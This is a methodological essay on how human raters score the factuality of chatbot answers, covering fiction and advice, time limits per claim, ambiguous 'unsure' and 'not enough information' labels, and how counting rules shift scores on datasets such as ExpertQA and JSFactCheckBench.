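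Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) applied a version of it to chit-chat in *Rome was built in 1776*. Their raters first scored how far each reply needed verifying, and replies that scored low received "N/A" for factual consistency. This removed a third of the otherwise appropriate replies. Most of their examples are easy to accept, such as "I like poutine and chili cheese fries too". But they also classify "I live in the Arctic region" as non-verifiable personal information. That could be true of a human speaker but not of the GPT-2 models in this study, so a user who took the reply literally would believe something false. Raters still agreed little about the factual consistency of the replies that did need checking, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.15.

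**One rule is to exclude only the invented claims.** Raters skip the characters and plot but check what the text asserts about the real world. *RAVEL* (2026) tells annotators of writing tasks to "Fact-check if there is factual content." In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, annotators counted a fabricated "real-world claim presented as factual" as a hallucination. The argument for this rule is that readers pick up facts from fiction, and a false date misleads them as easily in a novel as in an encyclopaedia. The rule is harder on raters, who have to work out what the writer invented on purpose. Agreement in *Halluscoring 2026* was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94 for each of 17 models, but it doesn't show how well raters would make that judgment, because the annotators compared answers with verified correct ones, which a story doesn't have.

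Raters should judge a story by its internal consistency. A character who dies in chapter two shouldn't turn up alive in chapter five without an explanation. Raters can find such errors without searching the web, and readers care about them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to score answers from 1 to 5 and, for creative requests, to treat factuality as "internal consistency rather than real-world truth".

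Consistency and truth are different properties, but here both go into one average, so a chatbot could raise its "factuality" score by writing more consistent stories. To validate the scores, three of the researchers rated the same 30 answers. Their factuality ratings were usually within a point of each other, but weighted kappa was 0.005, so they agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Amani and colleagues note that kappa can be low when one person is consistently harsher than another. The 30 answers also included a mixture of request types, so the result doesn't show that stories caused the low agreement, but it gives little reason to trust the human ratings or the automatic ones.

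There is better evidence that errors in stories are hard to define. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model plant errors in good answers, for instance by swapping a name or reversing cause and effect. They then checked by hand whether each change had spoiled the answer, looking mainly at internal consistency in creative pieces. The changes had spoiled 92% of 64 answers to hard technical and logical questions, but only 59% of 32 creative ones. Swapping the name of a software library breaks the code, but a story often works just as well with a different name. The researchers therefore based their main results on the hard questions alone.

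*Human-AI Complementarity* counts a recommendation as accurate if it is "reasonable and widely held". The guidelines that Metropolitansky and Larson gave their annotators leave advice out. They define a factual claim as something that evidence could show to be true or false, and that is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what to look for. An answer that consists of advice, such as their example "Try to show appreciation to your friends", may therefore contain no claims. If a sentence of advice or opinion also contains a fact, the fact still counts.

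Both approaches suit their purpose. Metropolitansky and Larson wanted to select sentences for fact-checking, and a fact-checker can't look up whether you should appreciate your friends. But leaving out advice is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe to rely on. "You should look at the sun through binoculars" contains no false statement, and following it could blind you. The phrase "widely held" weakens the soundness rule, because common advice can be wrong and good new advice may not be common yet. Raters also need some expertise to know what is reasonable.

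### A novel, a recipe and a fake news item

Three hypothetical requests show where the rules differ. In the first, a user asks for a chapter of a historical novel about the Great Fire of London. In the chapter, a fictional apprentice called Ned sees the fire start in Pudding Lane, and it burns for two weeks. The street is correct, but the real fire lasted about four days.

The second user asks for a bean stew recipe. The instructions are to simmer dried red kidney beans for five minutes and serve. Kidney beans cooked so briefly can cause food poisoning.

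In the third example, a teacher wants a fake news item for a lesson on misinformation. The model names the mayor of a real city and falsely writes that she resigned yesterday.

| Rule | Historical novel | Recipe | Fake news item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the whole response | Not applicable | Not applicable, if the rule covers instructions | Not applicable |
| Exclude only invented claims | One claim supported, one contradicted | Contradicted, if the cooking time counts as a claim | Not applicable to a rater who sees the request |
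| Internal consistency | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Soundness of advice | No advice to judge | Fail | No advice to judge |

For the novel, excluding only the invented claims is the most informative rule, because raters still flag the two weeks as inaccurate. Whether that inaccuracy is an error depends on the request. A user who asked for an accurate picture of 1666 could reasonably complain, while one who wanted an exciting story may prefer the extra ten days. Genre alone can't settle this. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) defines creative writing to include fables and fan fiction but also literary memoirs, even autobiographical ones, which are full of claims about real people.

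The recipe is the clearest argument against a blanket exclusion because its one error could make someone ill, and only the soundness rule is sure to catch it. VeriScore's extractor would probably drop the sentence because it is an instruction. A better approach is to restate the instruction as the claim behind it, such as "Dried kidney beans are safe to eat after simmering for five minutes", which a rater can quickly look up. This brings most cooking times, drug doses and repair steps back into the factuality score. It doesn't help with advice like "Follow your heart", which can stay out. *Anatomy of Post-Training* excludes tutorials and step-by-step instructions from its definition of creative writing, so a rubric can exempt fiction without exempting them.

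The fake news item is hard to recognise without the teacher's request. For question-answering, *VERISCORE* gives its extractor the user's question along with each sentence, but for other kinds of text it gives only nearby sentences as context. A convincing fake would then look like news, and its claims would probably count as unsupported. A human rater who has read the request can see that the model followed it. But anyone who finds the item outside that conversation will read a false claim about a real person, and under the internal-consistency rule the model would score better for making the item convincing. This problem is more about harm than factuality, so it needs a separate label.

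### When one label covers two problems

Raters also need each label to have only one meaning. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) built a system that checks its facts while it writes, and scored its answers with VeriScore. To test whether VeriScore's results matched human judgments, they recruited six annotators to label single sentences as factual, nonfactual or "unable to decide". The annotators could see the whole response and the original prompt, and could search the web. Their instructions said that "if the sentence contains no claims, you may select 'unable to decide.'"

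Taken literally, that makes "unable to decide" a "not applicable" label, but the name suggests "unsure", and an annotator who has searched for ten minutes without success might well choose it. Chen and colleagues collected 120 annotations, of which 25 were "unable to decide". They acknowledged that annotators might have chosen it for various reasons, and excluded all 25. On the remaining 95, Cohen's kappa between the annotators and VeriScore was 0.65 for the new system and 0.61 for a simpler comparison system.

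Dropping the 25 sentences was right if they were ones like "Here is an overview". If they were claims that the annotators couldn't settle, the kappa values cover only the easier sentences and probably make VeriScore look better than it is. A factuality percentage would be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose annotators had called 80 of the other 95 sentences factual. The score would be 84% if the 25 contained no claims, but 67% if they were unconfirmed claims that counted against the model. Giving annotators a separate button for each case would have removed the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

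### How exclusions raise a score

In the earlier example of 100 responses, 70 are accurate, 20 are inaccurate and 10 are stories, so the score without the stories is 77.8%. If 10 of the inaccurate responses are how-to answers, and the raters mark them "not applicable" because they consist of instructions, the score rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, even though the responses are the same.

This case is extreme because the raters excluded only wrong answers. If they applied the rule evenly, they would exclude accurate how-to answers too, but the score could still change. Suppose 20 of 30 how-to answers are accurate. Excluding all 30 leaves 50 accurate answers out of 60, or 83.3%, which is still higher than the 77.8% with them included. In general, excluding a group raises the score when the group is less accurate than the rest and lowers it when the group is more accurate.

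The effect can also distort a comparison between two models that make the same mistakes. Suppose one writes "Simmer the beans for five minutes" and the other writes "Kidney beans need five minutes of simmering". If raters mark instructions as not applicable, only the second model loses points. With 10 such errors in 100 responses, the first would score 87.5% and the second 77.8%, purely because of their grammar.

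Raters may, without meaning to, mark an answer "not applicable" because it is awkward to check. If awkward answers are also wrong more often, their errors disappear from the score. One safeguard is to have raters decide whether there is anything to check before they see any evidence. Santhanam and colleagues did this by showing raters only the conversation and the reply in the first stage, then the passage to check the reply against in the second.

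Another option is to publish how many responses of each kind the raters excluded. Readers can't correct a score of 87.5% on its own, but if they know that the raters excluded 10 stories and 10 how-to answers, they can work out the range of possible scores with the how-to answers included. The score would be 77.8% (70 out of 90) if all the how-to answers were wrong and 88.9% (80 out of 90) if all were right.

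## Experts given two to three minutes per claim

A checkable claim can still be hard to rate if the evidence takes longer to find than the rubric allows. Malaviya and colleagues, who released the ExpertQA dataset in 2023 and published it in 2024, told their raters to spend no more than two to three minutes verifying each claim. The claims came from long answers on medicine, law and 30 other fields. Thorne and colleagues had given similar advice, but for single-fact claims about Wikipedia pages.

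### Experts and their own questions

Malaviya and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. To qualify, people needed a formal education in their field and at least three years of work in it. They wrote 2,177 questions that had come up in their jobs or that they were curious about, and 484 participants rated answers to their own questions. One question, from music, was about which exercises would suit a teenager with puberphonia, a voice that stays high after puberty. Another, from engineering, was about how licensing a small modular nuclear reactor would differ from licensing a large plant.

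The experts knew their fields but not necessarily the answers. The instructions called for difficult technical questions that a single web page might not fully answer, so checking an answer could mean combining several sources.

Microsoft's Bing Chat and five set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-4 produced the answers, with citations. These systems date from 2023, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models. Rating speed has changed less. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three Japanese raters also averaged about three minutes per claim.

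Each answer had at most ten sentences, and each sentence counted as one claim. Besides judging support, source reliability and correctness, the expert rated how relevant the claim was and whether it needed a citation, then rewrote it to remove any errors. The five labels for correctness had strict definitions:

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Definitely correct | "Absolutely sure that every word of the claim is correct" |
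| Probably correct | Not certain, but the whole claim is probably right |
| Unsure | "Cannot make an informed judgment about the claim" |
| Likely incorrect | Not certain, but parts of the claim are probably wrong |
| Definitely incorrect | Absolutely sure that at least one part of the claim is incorrect |

Choosing "definitely correct" takes more work than choosing "definitely incorrect", because a rater must check every part of a claim rather than stop at the first error. For example, one answer states that AI can help architects optimise space, reduce waste, integrate renewable energy and adapt to changing environments. A rater must be sure of all four to rate it "definitely correct". When time is short, long true sentences will therefore tend to be rated "probably correct".

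Some errors are also easy to miss in a hurry. An answer about illegally obtained evidence cites the US Supreme Court case *James v. Illinois*, then says the court reaffirmed its statement in two further cases. Both are *United States v. Havens*, listed once by name and once with its reference number. The court decided *Havens* in 1980 and *James* in 1990, so it can't have reaffirmed *James* in *Havens*. But the passage next to the claim contains the words "We reaffirm this assessment", and a rater who skimmed it could easily accept the claim. To notice the error, the rater has to compare the dates of two cases that the answer cites in different sentences.

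### How long the raters really took

Raters could judge correctness from their own expertise, the evidence that came with the answer and "minimal browsing on the internet". The suggested limit of two to three minutes per claim was not enforced. Malaviya and colleagues told raters not to rush, and paid a bonus on top of the $15 hourly rate to those who needed longer than planned.

On average, an answer contained 5.79 claims and took 13.83 minutes to rate:

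13.83 minutes / 5.79 claims = 2.4 minutes per claim

That time had to cover all five judgements and the rewriting, as well as reading the question and answer. If raters had spent two minutes verifying each claim, verification would have taken 11.6 minutes per answer and left a little over two minutes for everything else. They probably spent well under two minutes verifying a typical claim. An expert who already knows whether a claim is true may need only seconds, but others may have given up on a claim before the limit.

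Citations meant to help the raters often made their work harder. When GPT-4 had to supply links from memory, the linked page's content was completely different from the claim more than 60% of the time. A rater then had to open the page, look in vain for the relevant passage and start a new search.

The experts called just over half the claims "definitely correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest this may be because it is hard to judge factuality confidently in a short time. In many fields, the experts rated over 85% of claims as correct, so they must have rated a good number only "probably correct". This fits the explanation, since a rater who finds nothing wrong but can't check every detail should choose that label.

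The strict definition of "definitely correct" could have had the same effect. Even after an hour of reading, a careful engineer might hesitate to vouch for every word of a sentence about what AI can do for architects. Some claims were also wrong. Separating these causes would require a second group of experts to rate the same claims with more time, which Malaviya and colleagues did not try. The short time per claim is a plausible cause, but the size of its effect is unknown.

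### What happens to "unsure"

Malaviya and colleagues also used the expert labels to test an automatic version of FActScore. For this test, they counted "definitely correct" and "probably correct" as factual and the other three labels as non-factual. "Unsure" therefore counted as non-factual, although it was defined to mean that the rater could not make an informed judgement.

Suppose experts rate 100 claims and choose "definitely correct" for 52, "probably correct" for 33, "unsure" for 8, "likely incorrect" for 5 and "definitely incorrect" for 2. Reducing these ratings to two labels, with "unsure" counted as non-factual, gives 85 factual claims and 15 non-factual ones, though the experts rated only seven of those 15 as likely or definitely incorrect. If an automatic rater finds good evidence for the eight "unsure" claims and labels them true, it is scored as wrong on all eight.

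In the actual test, the program's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.92 on factual claims and only 0.12 on non-factual ones. Malaviya and colleagues concluded that it struggled to recognise non-factual claims. They are probably right, given such a low score, but the "unsure" claims make the program look somewhat worse than it is.

The two-label version also hides doubts about "probably correct" claims by giving them full credit, though a longer search would show some of them to be false. A short search can therefore lower a factuality score, because raters can't confirm some true claims in time, and also raise it, because they accept some plausible false ones. The score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

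"Unsure" may also have covered sentences with nothing to check. The participants marked 207 of their questions as requests for an opinion and 251 as requests for advice, and the answers to these must have included sentences that no search could confirm. The correctness question had no "not applicable" option, so raters had to give such sentences one of the five labels. "Unsure" is therefore as ambiguous as "unable to decide" was in the test by Chen and colleagues.

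### One expert per claim

Only one expert rated each claim in ExpertQA, so it has no usual figure for agreement between raters. A second specialist in the same narrow subject is hard to find and would have doubled the cost.

As a substitute, Malaviya and colleagues checked some of the labels themselves. They took 60 questions each from engineering and medicine, two fields in which they had expertise, or about 700 claims in total at the average answer length. They recorded whether they agreed with each label the expert had given a claim, and for most types of label they agreed more than 85% of the time.

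This check is weaker than it sounds because the checkers could see the label they were judging. A checker can easily accept "probably correct" when someone has already chosen it, even if they would have picked "unsure" on their own. The check also covers only two of the 32 fields. Blind ratings can give very different results. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists re-rated 30 claims on which a program's verdict differed from the ExpertQA label, and they disagreed with that label on 28.

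### Three minutes on PubMed

The ExpertQA labels don't record whether a longer search would have settled an "unsure" claim. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) asked their raters that question in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* The claims came from tweets, not a language model, but many are short statements that a chatbot might also make, such as "dantrolene treats malignant hyperthermia".

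Two raters checked 1,448 claims against PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. They had backgrounds in computational linguistics and experience with medical posts, but no medical training. For each claim, they started with a ready-made search that combined its two medical terms. For example, the search for the claim that H2 blockers (a type of stomach medicine) treat SpO2 (a measure of oxygen in the blood) was "(H2 blocker) AND (SpO2)". They read the titles and abstracts of the first five results. If these didn't settle the claim, they reworded the search. If they still had no evidence after three minutes of these new searches, they labeled the claim "unverifiable".

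| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 679 | 46.9% |
| Partially supported | 224 | 15.5% |
| Partially refuted | 38 | 2.6% |
| Refuted | 60 | 4.1% |
| Unverifiable | 447 | 30.9% |

The ready-made search was enough for 757 claims, which left 691 for the second stage. The raters found evidence for 244 of these (35%), so nearly a third of all the claims still had no verdict on whether they were true. Wührl and colleagues don't report how quickly the raters found this evidence, but with more than three minutes per claim they would probably have found evidence for more claims.

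In a sample of 50 successful second-stage searches, the raters had mostly replaced everyday language with researchers' terms. They changed "Rona" to "corona", spelled out "IBS" as "irritable bowel syndrome" and replaced the brand name Tecentriq with the drug's generic name, atezolizumab. The evidence was already in PubMed, but searches using the original wording had missed it. A rater who doesn't think of the right term within three minutes will call a well-studied claim unverifiable.

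For each unverifiable claim, the raters also said how confident they were that further searching would turn up evidence:

| Rater's view | Share of the 447 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident that evidence exists | 4.7% | Magnesium glycinate (100–200 mg) benefits the immune system |
| Pretty confident that evidence exists | 15.9% | Being trapped in a fire causes PTSD |
| Cannot judge | 54.1% | |
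| Pretty sure that no evidence exists | 15.2% | Strontium in "chem trails" causes cancer |
| Very sure that no evidence exists | 8.9% | "Anti-everythings" make people moodier |

The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%. The raters estimated that more time would probably have settled about 92 claims and would not have helped with about 108. For more than half, they could not tell whether more time would have helped. That is reasonable after a few minutes of unsuccessful searching, but it limits how much the ratings can explain. Nobody continued the searches afterwards to check whether the confident raters were right.

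Negated claims were especially hard to settle. Experts most often rated claims that something causes or treats a condition as "supported", but rated claims that it does not as "refuted" or "unverifiable". The difference was statistically significant for both causes and treatments. A plausible reason is that researchers publish fewer studies that find no effect, and those studies may not rule one out. This matters for chatbots because reassuring medical answers often contain negated claims, such as "This drug does not cause hair loss", which may be true but much harder to confirm than the opposite claim.

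Vague claims were also hard to verify. The claim that "inappropriate cleaning methods" cause "outbreaks" could refer to almost any germ, building or cleaning product, while "dantrolene" and "malignant hyperthermia" are precise search terms. Claims about environmental factors also seemed harder, possibly because PubMed is the wrong place to look. But a claim's wording is a poor guide to whether it can be verified. When Wührl and colleagues trained a program to predict this from the text alone, it recognised only 18% of the unverifiable claims.

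### No evidence, or none found in time

In the PubMed study, whether a claim was judged "unverifiable" depended partly on who was searching and for how long. Wührl and colleagues gave ten claims to nine students of computational linguistics and ten people with a biomedical background. Agreement within each group was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 for the students and 0.22 for the biomedical group, so expertise didn't make the raters more consistent. But the students' majority verdict was "unverifiable" for seven claims, and the biomedical group's majority found support for two of those, so those two could be verified. Ten claims are far too few to estimate how much expertise helps.

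For other claims, more searching would not help. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to judge health claims from Reddit. A program gave the experts ten summaries of randomised trials for each claim, so they didn't have to search. In the final round, all five judged the same five claims, and 20 of their 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts".

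That result alone could mean the program had picked the wrong trials. But the experts also identified reasons why a suitable trial may never take place. Some claims don't name a treatment that researchers could test. Some trials would be unethical, such as one that made people smoke, or impractical because they need an unusual combination of patients and treatments. Others would produce results of no use to doctors. One Reddit user thought grapefruit might change how two epilepsy drugs work. No randomised trial had tested this in epilepsy patients taking oxcarbazepine, one of the two drugs, and such a trial may not be feasible.

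Even here, "no evidence exists" means only that there is no evidence of a particular kind. A pharmacologist might answer the grapefruit question from laboratory studies or case reports. A rater who can use only PubMed may fail to confirm a claim that they could check in a minute with a government report.

| Why the rater found nothing | Example | Would more time help? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is too vague to test | "Anti-everythings" make people moodier | No |
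| Nobody has done the study | A trial of grapefruit with oxcarbazepine in epilepsy | No, but other kinds of evidence might |
| The evidence is outside the permitted source | A figure that appears only in a government report | Only if the rater may look elsewhere |
| The evidence is there, but the rater missed it | Probably the claim about fires and PTSD | Yes |

"Unverifiable" is a fair label for the first case. The last one should be called "not verified in time", because it describes only the search, not whether the claim is true. The distinction matters to readers deciding what to doubt. If no scientist has found anything to suggest that strontium from aeroplanes causes cancer, readers have some reason to doubt the chem trails claim. They have little reason to doubt the claim about fires and PTSD just because a rater couldn't find a paper on it in three minutes.

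Thorne and colleagues partly separated these cases. They told raters to choose "not enough information" if a claim could be verified from public information the rater didn't have, and a different label if no public source could settle the claim because it was vague, personal or implausible. A rubric could also have raters who choose "not enough information" record whether they finished looking or stopped because time ran out.

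### What a time limit buys

The best argument for a time limit is that raters can cover more claims. ExpertQA contains roughly 12,600 claims, which would take about 500 hours to rate at the experts' average pace. The raters for FACTORY, the set of difficult prompts, took about 12 minutes per sentence. At that pace, ExpertQA would have taken about 2,500 hours, and the basic pay would have risen from around $7,500 to $38,000.

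More claims make a score more precise. Suppose a team can pay for 100 hours of rating, and 80% of a model's claims are true. At 2.4 minutes each, the raters get through 2,500 claims, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, they manage 300 claims, and the margin is about 4.5 points. (The real margins would be wider, since claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.)

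However, a larger sample makes the score more precise without correcting for evidence that raters keep missing. If 80% of the claims are true, but the hurried raters can't confirm a tenth of those and the team counts them against the model, the score drops to 72%.

A time limit also makes raters' effort more equal. Without one, a rater might spend half an hour on one model's claims while a colleague spends a minute on another's, and the models would seem to differ in accuracy because the raters differed in diligence. A limit also discourages raters from searching until they find a page that agrees with them. It does little harm when claims are easy. Thorne and colleagues compared their regular raters with expert raters who had no suggested time limit. The regular raters found only 72% of the evidence sentences that the experts found, but the gaps were mostly in claims like "Akshay Kumar is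 an actor", for which an expert had listed 34 sentences and one would have been enough. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 claims themselves, only four had the wrong label.

Those claims were short, and raters checked them against the introductions of Wikipedia articles. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), which includes a similar Czech dataset, kept to three minutes and let raters choose "not enough info" if they found nothing. Some researchers allow more time when evidence is harder to put together. *FEVEROUS* (2021), in which raters also had to search tables and lists, allowed up to ten minutes.

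### What it costs

Giving raters the same time for every claim puts a model at a disadvantage if more of its claims are hard to look up. Suppose two models each make 100 true claims. Model A states about 90 well-known facts and 10 obscure ones, and Model B about 50 of each. If raters can confirm 98% of the well-known facts but only 60% of the obscure ones in three minutes, they will confirm about 94 of Model A's claims and 79 of Model B's.

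| | Well-known facts confirmed | Obscure facts confirmed | Score if the rest count as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 94% |
| Model B | 49 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 79% |

Model B loses 15 points for giving more unusual information, though it made no mistakes. Training models to do well on this score would encourage them to stick to information that everyone can find.

Leaving out the unsettled claims gives both models their correct score of 100% here, but it makes the score too high if the obscure claims are often false. Suppose half of Model B's obscure claims are false, so that its true accuracy is 75%, and raters settle 60% of the obscure claims, whether true or false. They would then confirm 49 well-known facts and 15 obscure ones, and refute 15 obscure claims. Without the unsettled claims, the score is 64 out of 79, or 81%. This is six points too high because the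 model's errors are among the claims that raters can't easily check.

Raters could spend three minutes on every claim and then return to a random sample of the unsettled ones with much more time. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 447 unverifiable claims in the PubMed study would take about 150 hours, but a sample of 50 would take only about 17. If the longer search settled 20 of the 50, the researchers could estimate that about 40% of the 447 claims (give or take 14 percentage points) were unsettled only because raters ran out of time.

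## Claims marked "not enough information"

Some claims stay unsettled however long raters search, and whoever calculates the score must decide how to count them. In JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese dataset from October 2026, that decision alone changes the score by 25 points. Ayana Niwa and colleagues built the dataset to test fact-checking programs and describe it in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Its human labels also show how factual the underlying answers were.

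### Three raters and ten pages

Niwa and colleagues drew 85 questions at random from JSocialFact, a dataset that Nakazato, Onishi and Suzuki (2024) compiled from posts on X and the Community Notes that users attach to misleading posts. The questions included "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?" and "Does drinking baking soda cure cancer?" Two models from a pool of eleven answered each question. A program split the 170 answers into claims, and 1,913 claims remained after the researchers removed duplicates and garbled text.

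For each claim, a language model wrote one search query, and the researchers kept up to ten results from 1,397 approved domains, mainly those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations. Three professional annotators independently read the question, the full answer and the pages in order, stopping as soon as they could decide. Each rating took about three minutes, and the three ratings for a claim cost about $7.50 in total. Rating the FActScore biographies cost roughly 12 cents per fact, but each fact usually received only one rating.

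The final labels were as follows:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Unevaluable | 175 | 9.1% |

This dataset's "not applicable" label is "unevaluable", which covers opinions, hypotheticals and remarks such as "I cannot provide detailed information". "The government allocates a large budget to scholarships" is also unevaluable because "large" has no stated standard, but the claim would be checkable if it gave a figure in yen.

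### Five scores from the same labels

| How to count the claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out unsettled claims | 929 / 1,179 | 78.8% |
| Count unsettled claims against the model | 929 / 1,738 | 53.5% |
| Count unevaluable text against it too | 929 / 1,913 | 48.6% |
| Give unsettled claims a quarter of a point | 1,068.75 / 1,738 | 61.5% |
| Count unsettled claims as true | 1,488 / 1,738 | 85.6% |

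The 78.8% figure is right for all checkable claims only if unsettled claims are true as often as settled ones. That is doubtful, because raters may find nothing on the web about a detail that a model invented, which leaves the claim unsettled. But true claims about obscure matters stay unsettled too, and the labels don't show how many of each there are.

Counting unsettled claims against the model gives a score of 53.5%. Amatya and colleagues also treat claims that the evidence does not settle as unsupported. The 53.5% is a pessimistic estimate of how many claims are true, because it assumes that all 559 unsettled claims are false. It makes more sense as a measure of how much a reader could confirm. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) also argues that if unsettled claims were excluded, a system could improve its score by making its evidence inaccessible. It therefore keeps all relevant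 claims in the denominator of its main score, and never reports the score over assessable claims without coverage, the share of claims that evaluators could assess. For JSFactCheckBench, that would mean reporting 53.5% as the main figure, then 78.8% with a coverage of 67.8%.

The quarter point comes from *Nomad* (2026), which scores reports by whether their cited sources support them. A claim gets 0.25 if none of its cited content can be retrieved and 0 if it is unsupported. Giving unsettled claims the same credit on JSFactCheckBench would amount to guessing that a quarter of them are true.

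There is little to be said for the 48.6%, which penalises a model for writing "The government should be more transparent".

The scores for checkable claims all follow from one formula, where *t* is the unknown share of unsettled claims that are true:

share of true claims = (929 + 559 × *t*) / 1,738

The result is 53.5% when *t* is 0 and 85.6% when *t* is 1. If the settled labels are right, the true share must lie between these figures, but the labels can't narrow the range further. Unlike a margin of error, the range would stay about as wide if another 10,000 claims were rated in the same way, because around a third of those would be unsettled too. Settling more of the existing claims would narrow it by one percentage point for about every 17 claims settled.

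The range also depends on the settled labels. If 6% of them were wrong, all in the same direction, both ends would move by about four points.

The choice of score can matter even more when models are compared. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write encyclopaedia articles from memory, and a program checked the claims against Wikipedia. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, the program found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unsettled. Leaving out the unsettled claims gives a precision of 97.1%, while counting them as errors gives 68.4%.

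On another sample, they compared three models:

| Model | Score without unsettled claims | Score over all claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.1% | 64.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, but Llama is 1.4 points behind DeepSeek in one and 13.1 points behind in the other. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower scores on obscure subjects to gaps in Wikipedia, and say that the models are still right about what they assert. Their data don't establish this, because the models are nearly always right about claims that can be checked against Wikipedia but could be much less reliable about the rest.

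A human annotator checked 99 of the program's verdicts, 33 for each label, and judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unsettled. The program therefore seems to have called too many claims refuted. This is a reason to be careful with scores that leave out unsettled claims, because they depend entirely on the split between supported and refuted.

### Ten pages and still no answer

In JSFactCheckBench, the label "not enough information" usually meant that the raters had pages to read but the pages did not contain the answer. Raters nearly always had at least one page, and the average was 9.4 per claim. Niwa and colleagues count two claims without any page, while the dataset's online description, *JSFactCheckBench Dataset Terms of Use*, lists 15. Both figures are below 1%.

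Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, stress that the label describes a claim together with a particular set of evidence, so the right label can change if the evidence does. They also separate cases with no relevant evidence from cases with related but incomplete evidence, which are easier to mislabel. Two people examined 250 claims paired with related text that was not supposed to settle them. About 11% of the pairs were faulty, for example because the text did support or refute the claim.

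The rules for JSFactCheckBench barred raters from writing their own searches, following links from a page, or using pages behind a login or paywall. The researchers also left out PDF files because reading documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much. This probably excluded useful evidence, since many of the questions concern medicine, nuclear energy and public services, where official reports often come as PDFs.

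They also excluded two fact-checking sites, which would have been among the best places to look because the questions come from widely circulated misinformation. The exclusion makes sense in a test for fact-checking programs, which could otherwise copy a published verdict. But it leaves more claims unsettled than necessary if the goal is to measure how accurate the answers were.

One of the guidelines' examples of an unsettled claim is that Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994, which a hospital record might settle. Another is that "according to sources close to the matter, there was a non-public agreement", which no public page is likely to confirm. Both kinds of claim count equally in the 559.

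The guidelines have a separate rule for claims that something has *not* happened, which were also hard to settle in the PubMed study. Their example is the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the pages mentions such an announcement, raters should choose "supported". As with the film missing from Julia Faye's Wikipedia page, the lack of any mention is decent evidence that there was no official announcement, but it would prove little about a private event.

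The released labels don't seem to follow this guideline consistently. According to *JSFactCheckBench Dataset Terms of Use*, 48 of the claims labeled "not enough information" assert the absence of an event, and their pages don't mention it. Moving these claims to "supported" would raise the 53.5% to 56.2% and the 78.8% to 79.6%. The upper limit would stay at 85.6% because it already includes them as true claims.

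### When one rater finds an answer

Niwa and colleagues combined three raters' labels into one for each claim. If one rater chose "supported" or "refuted" and the other two chose "not enough information", the researchers used the one rater's verdict, because it came with a page and a quotation. If raters split between "supported" and "refuted", the researchers used the majority label. They used "unevaluable" only if all three raters chose it, and otherwise ignored it and used the remaining labels. These rules settled 98% of the claims, and two further annotators discussed the rest.

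Letting a firm verdict override "not enough information" moves claims out of that category and into "supported" or "refuted". The 559 are the claims for which no rater's firm verdict stood, and a majority vote would probably have left more claims in that category. Each claim that moves to "supported" raises the 53.5% figure, and each one that moves to "refuted" lowers the 85.6% figure, so the range narrows. The effect on the 78.8% figure depends on how many claims move each way.

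The firm-verdict rule improves on a majority vote when raters miss evidence, but not when they read too much into it. Suppose the pages do settle a claim, but each rater independently has a 30% chance of overlooking the evidence. A majority vote would mark 22% of such claims "not enough information", while the firm-verdict rule would mark only 3% that way. Now suppose the pages do not settle the claim, but each rater has a 10% chance of reading a verdict into them. A majority vote would give a firm label to at most 3% of these claims, while the firm-verdict rule would give one to 27%.

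Raters probably overlooked some evidence here, since they had up to ten pages and spent about three minutes on a claim. A check by two other annotators suggests that overconfidence was not a large problem. They relabelled 50 claims after seeing the passage behind the original judgement, and both agreed with the final label on 94%. Because the sample was so small, the real figure could be from about 84% to 98%. The check also could not reveal evidence elsewhere that everyone had missed.

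A related dataset shows how much the rule for combining raters' judgments can affect the number of "not enough information" labels. In *Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts*, Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had two raters judge whether a document supported a claim, and a third settled any disagreement. The part of the dataset based on quiz questions had 13,642 pairs of claims and documents. Both raters chose "not enough information" for 6,905 of them. For another 2,277, one rater chose it while the other chose some form of "supported" or "refuted".

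| Rule for the 2,277 split pairs | Pairs marked "not enough information" | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The firm verdict wins | 6,905 | 51% |
| A third rater decides, as in the study | 7,663 | 56% |
| "Not enough information" wins | 9,182 | 67% |

The third rater sided with "not enough information" in at most a third of the split pairs. So the firm verdict usually stood, but a rule that always chose the firm verdict would have overruled the third rater in up to 758 cases.

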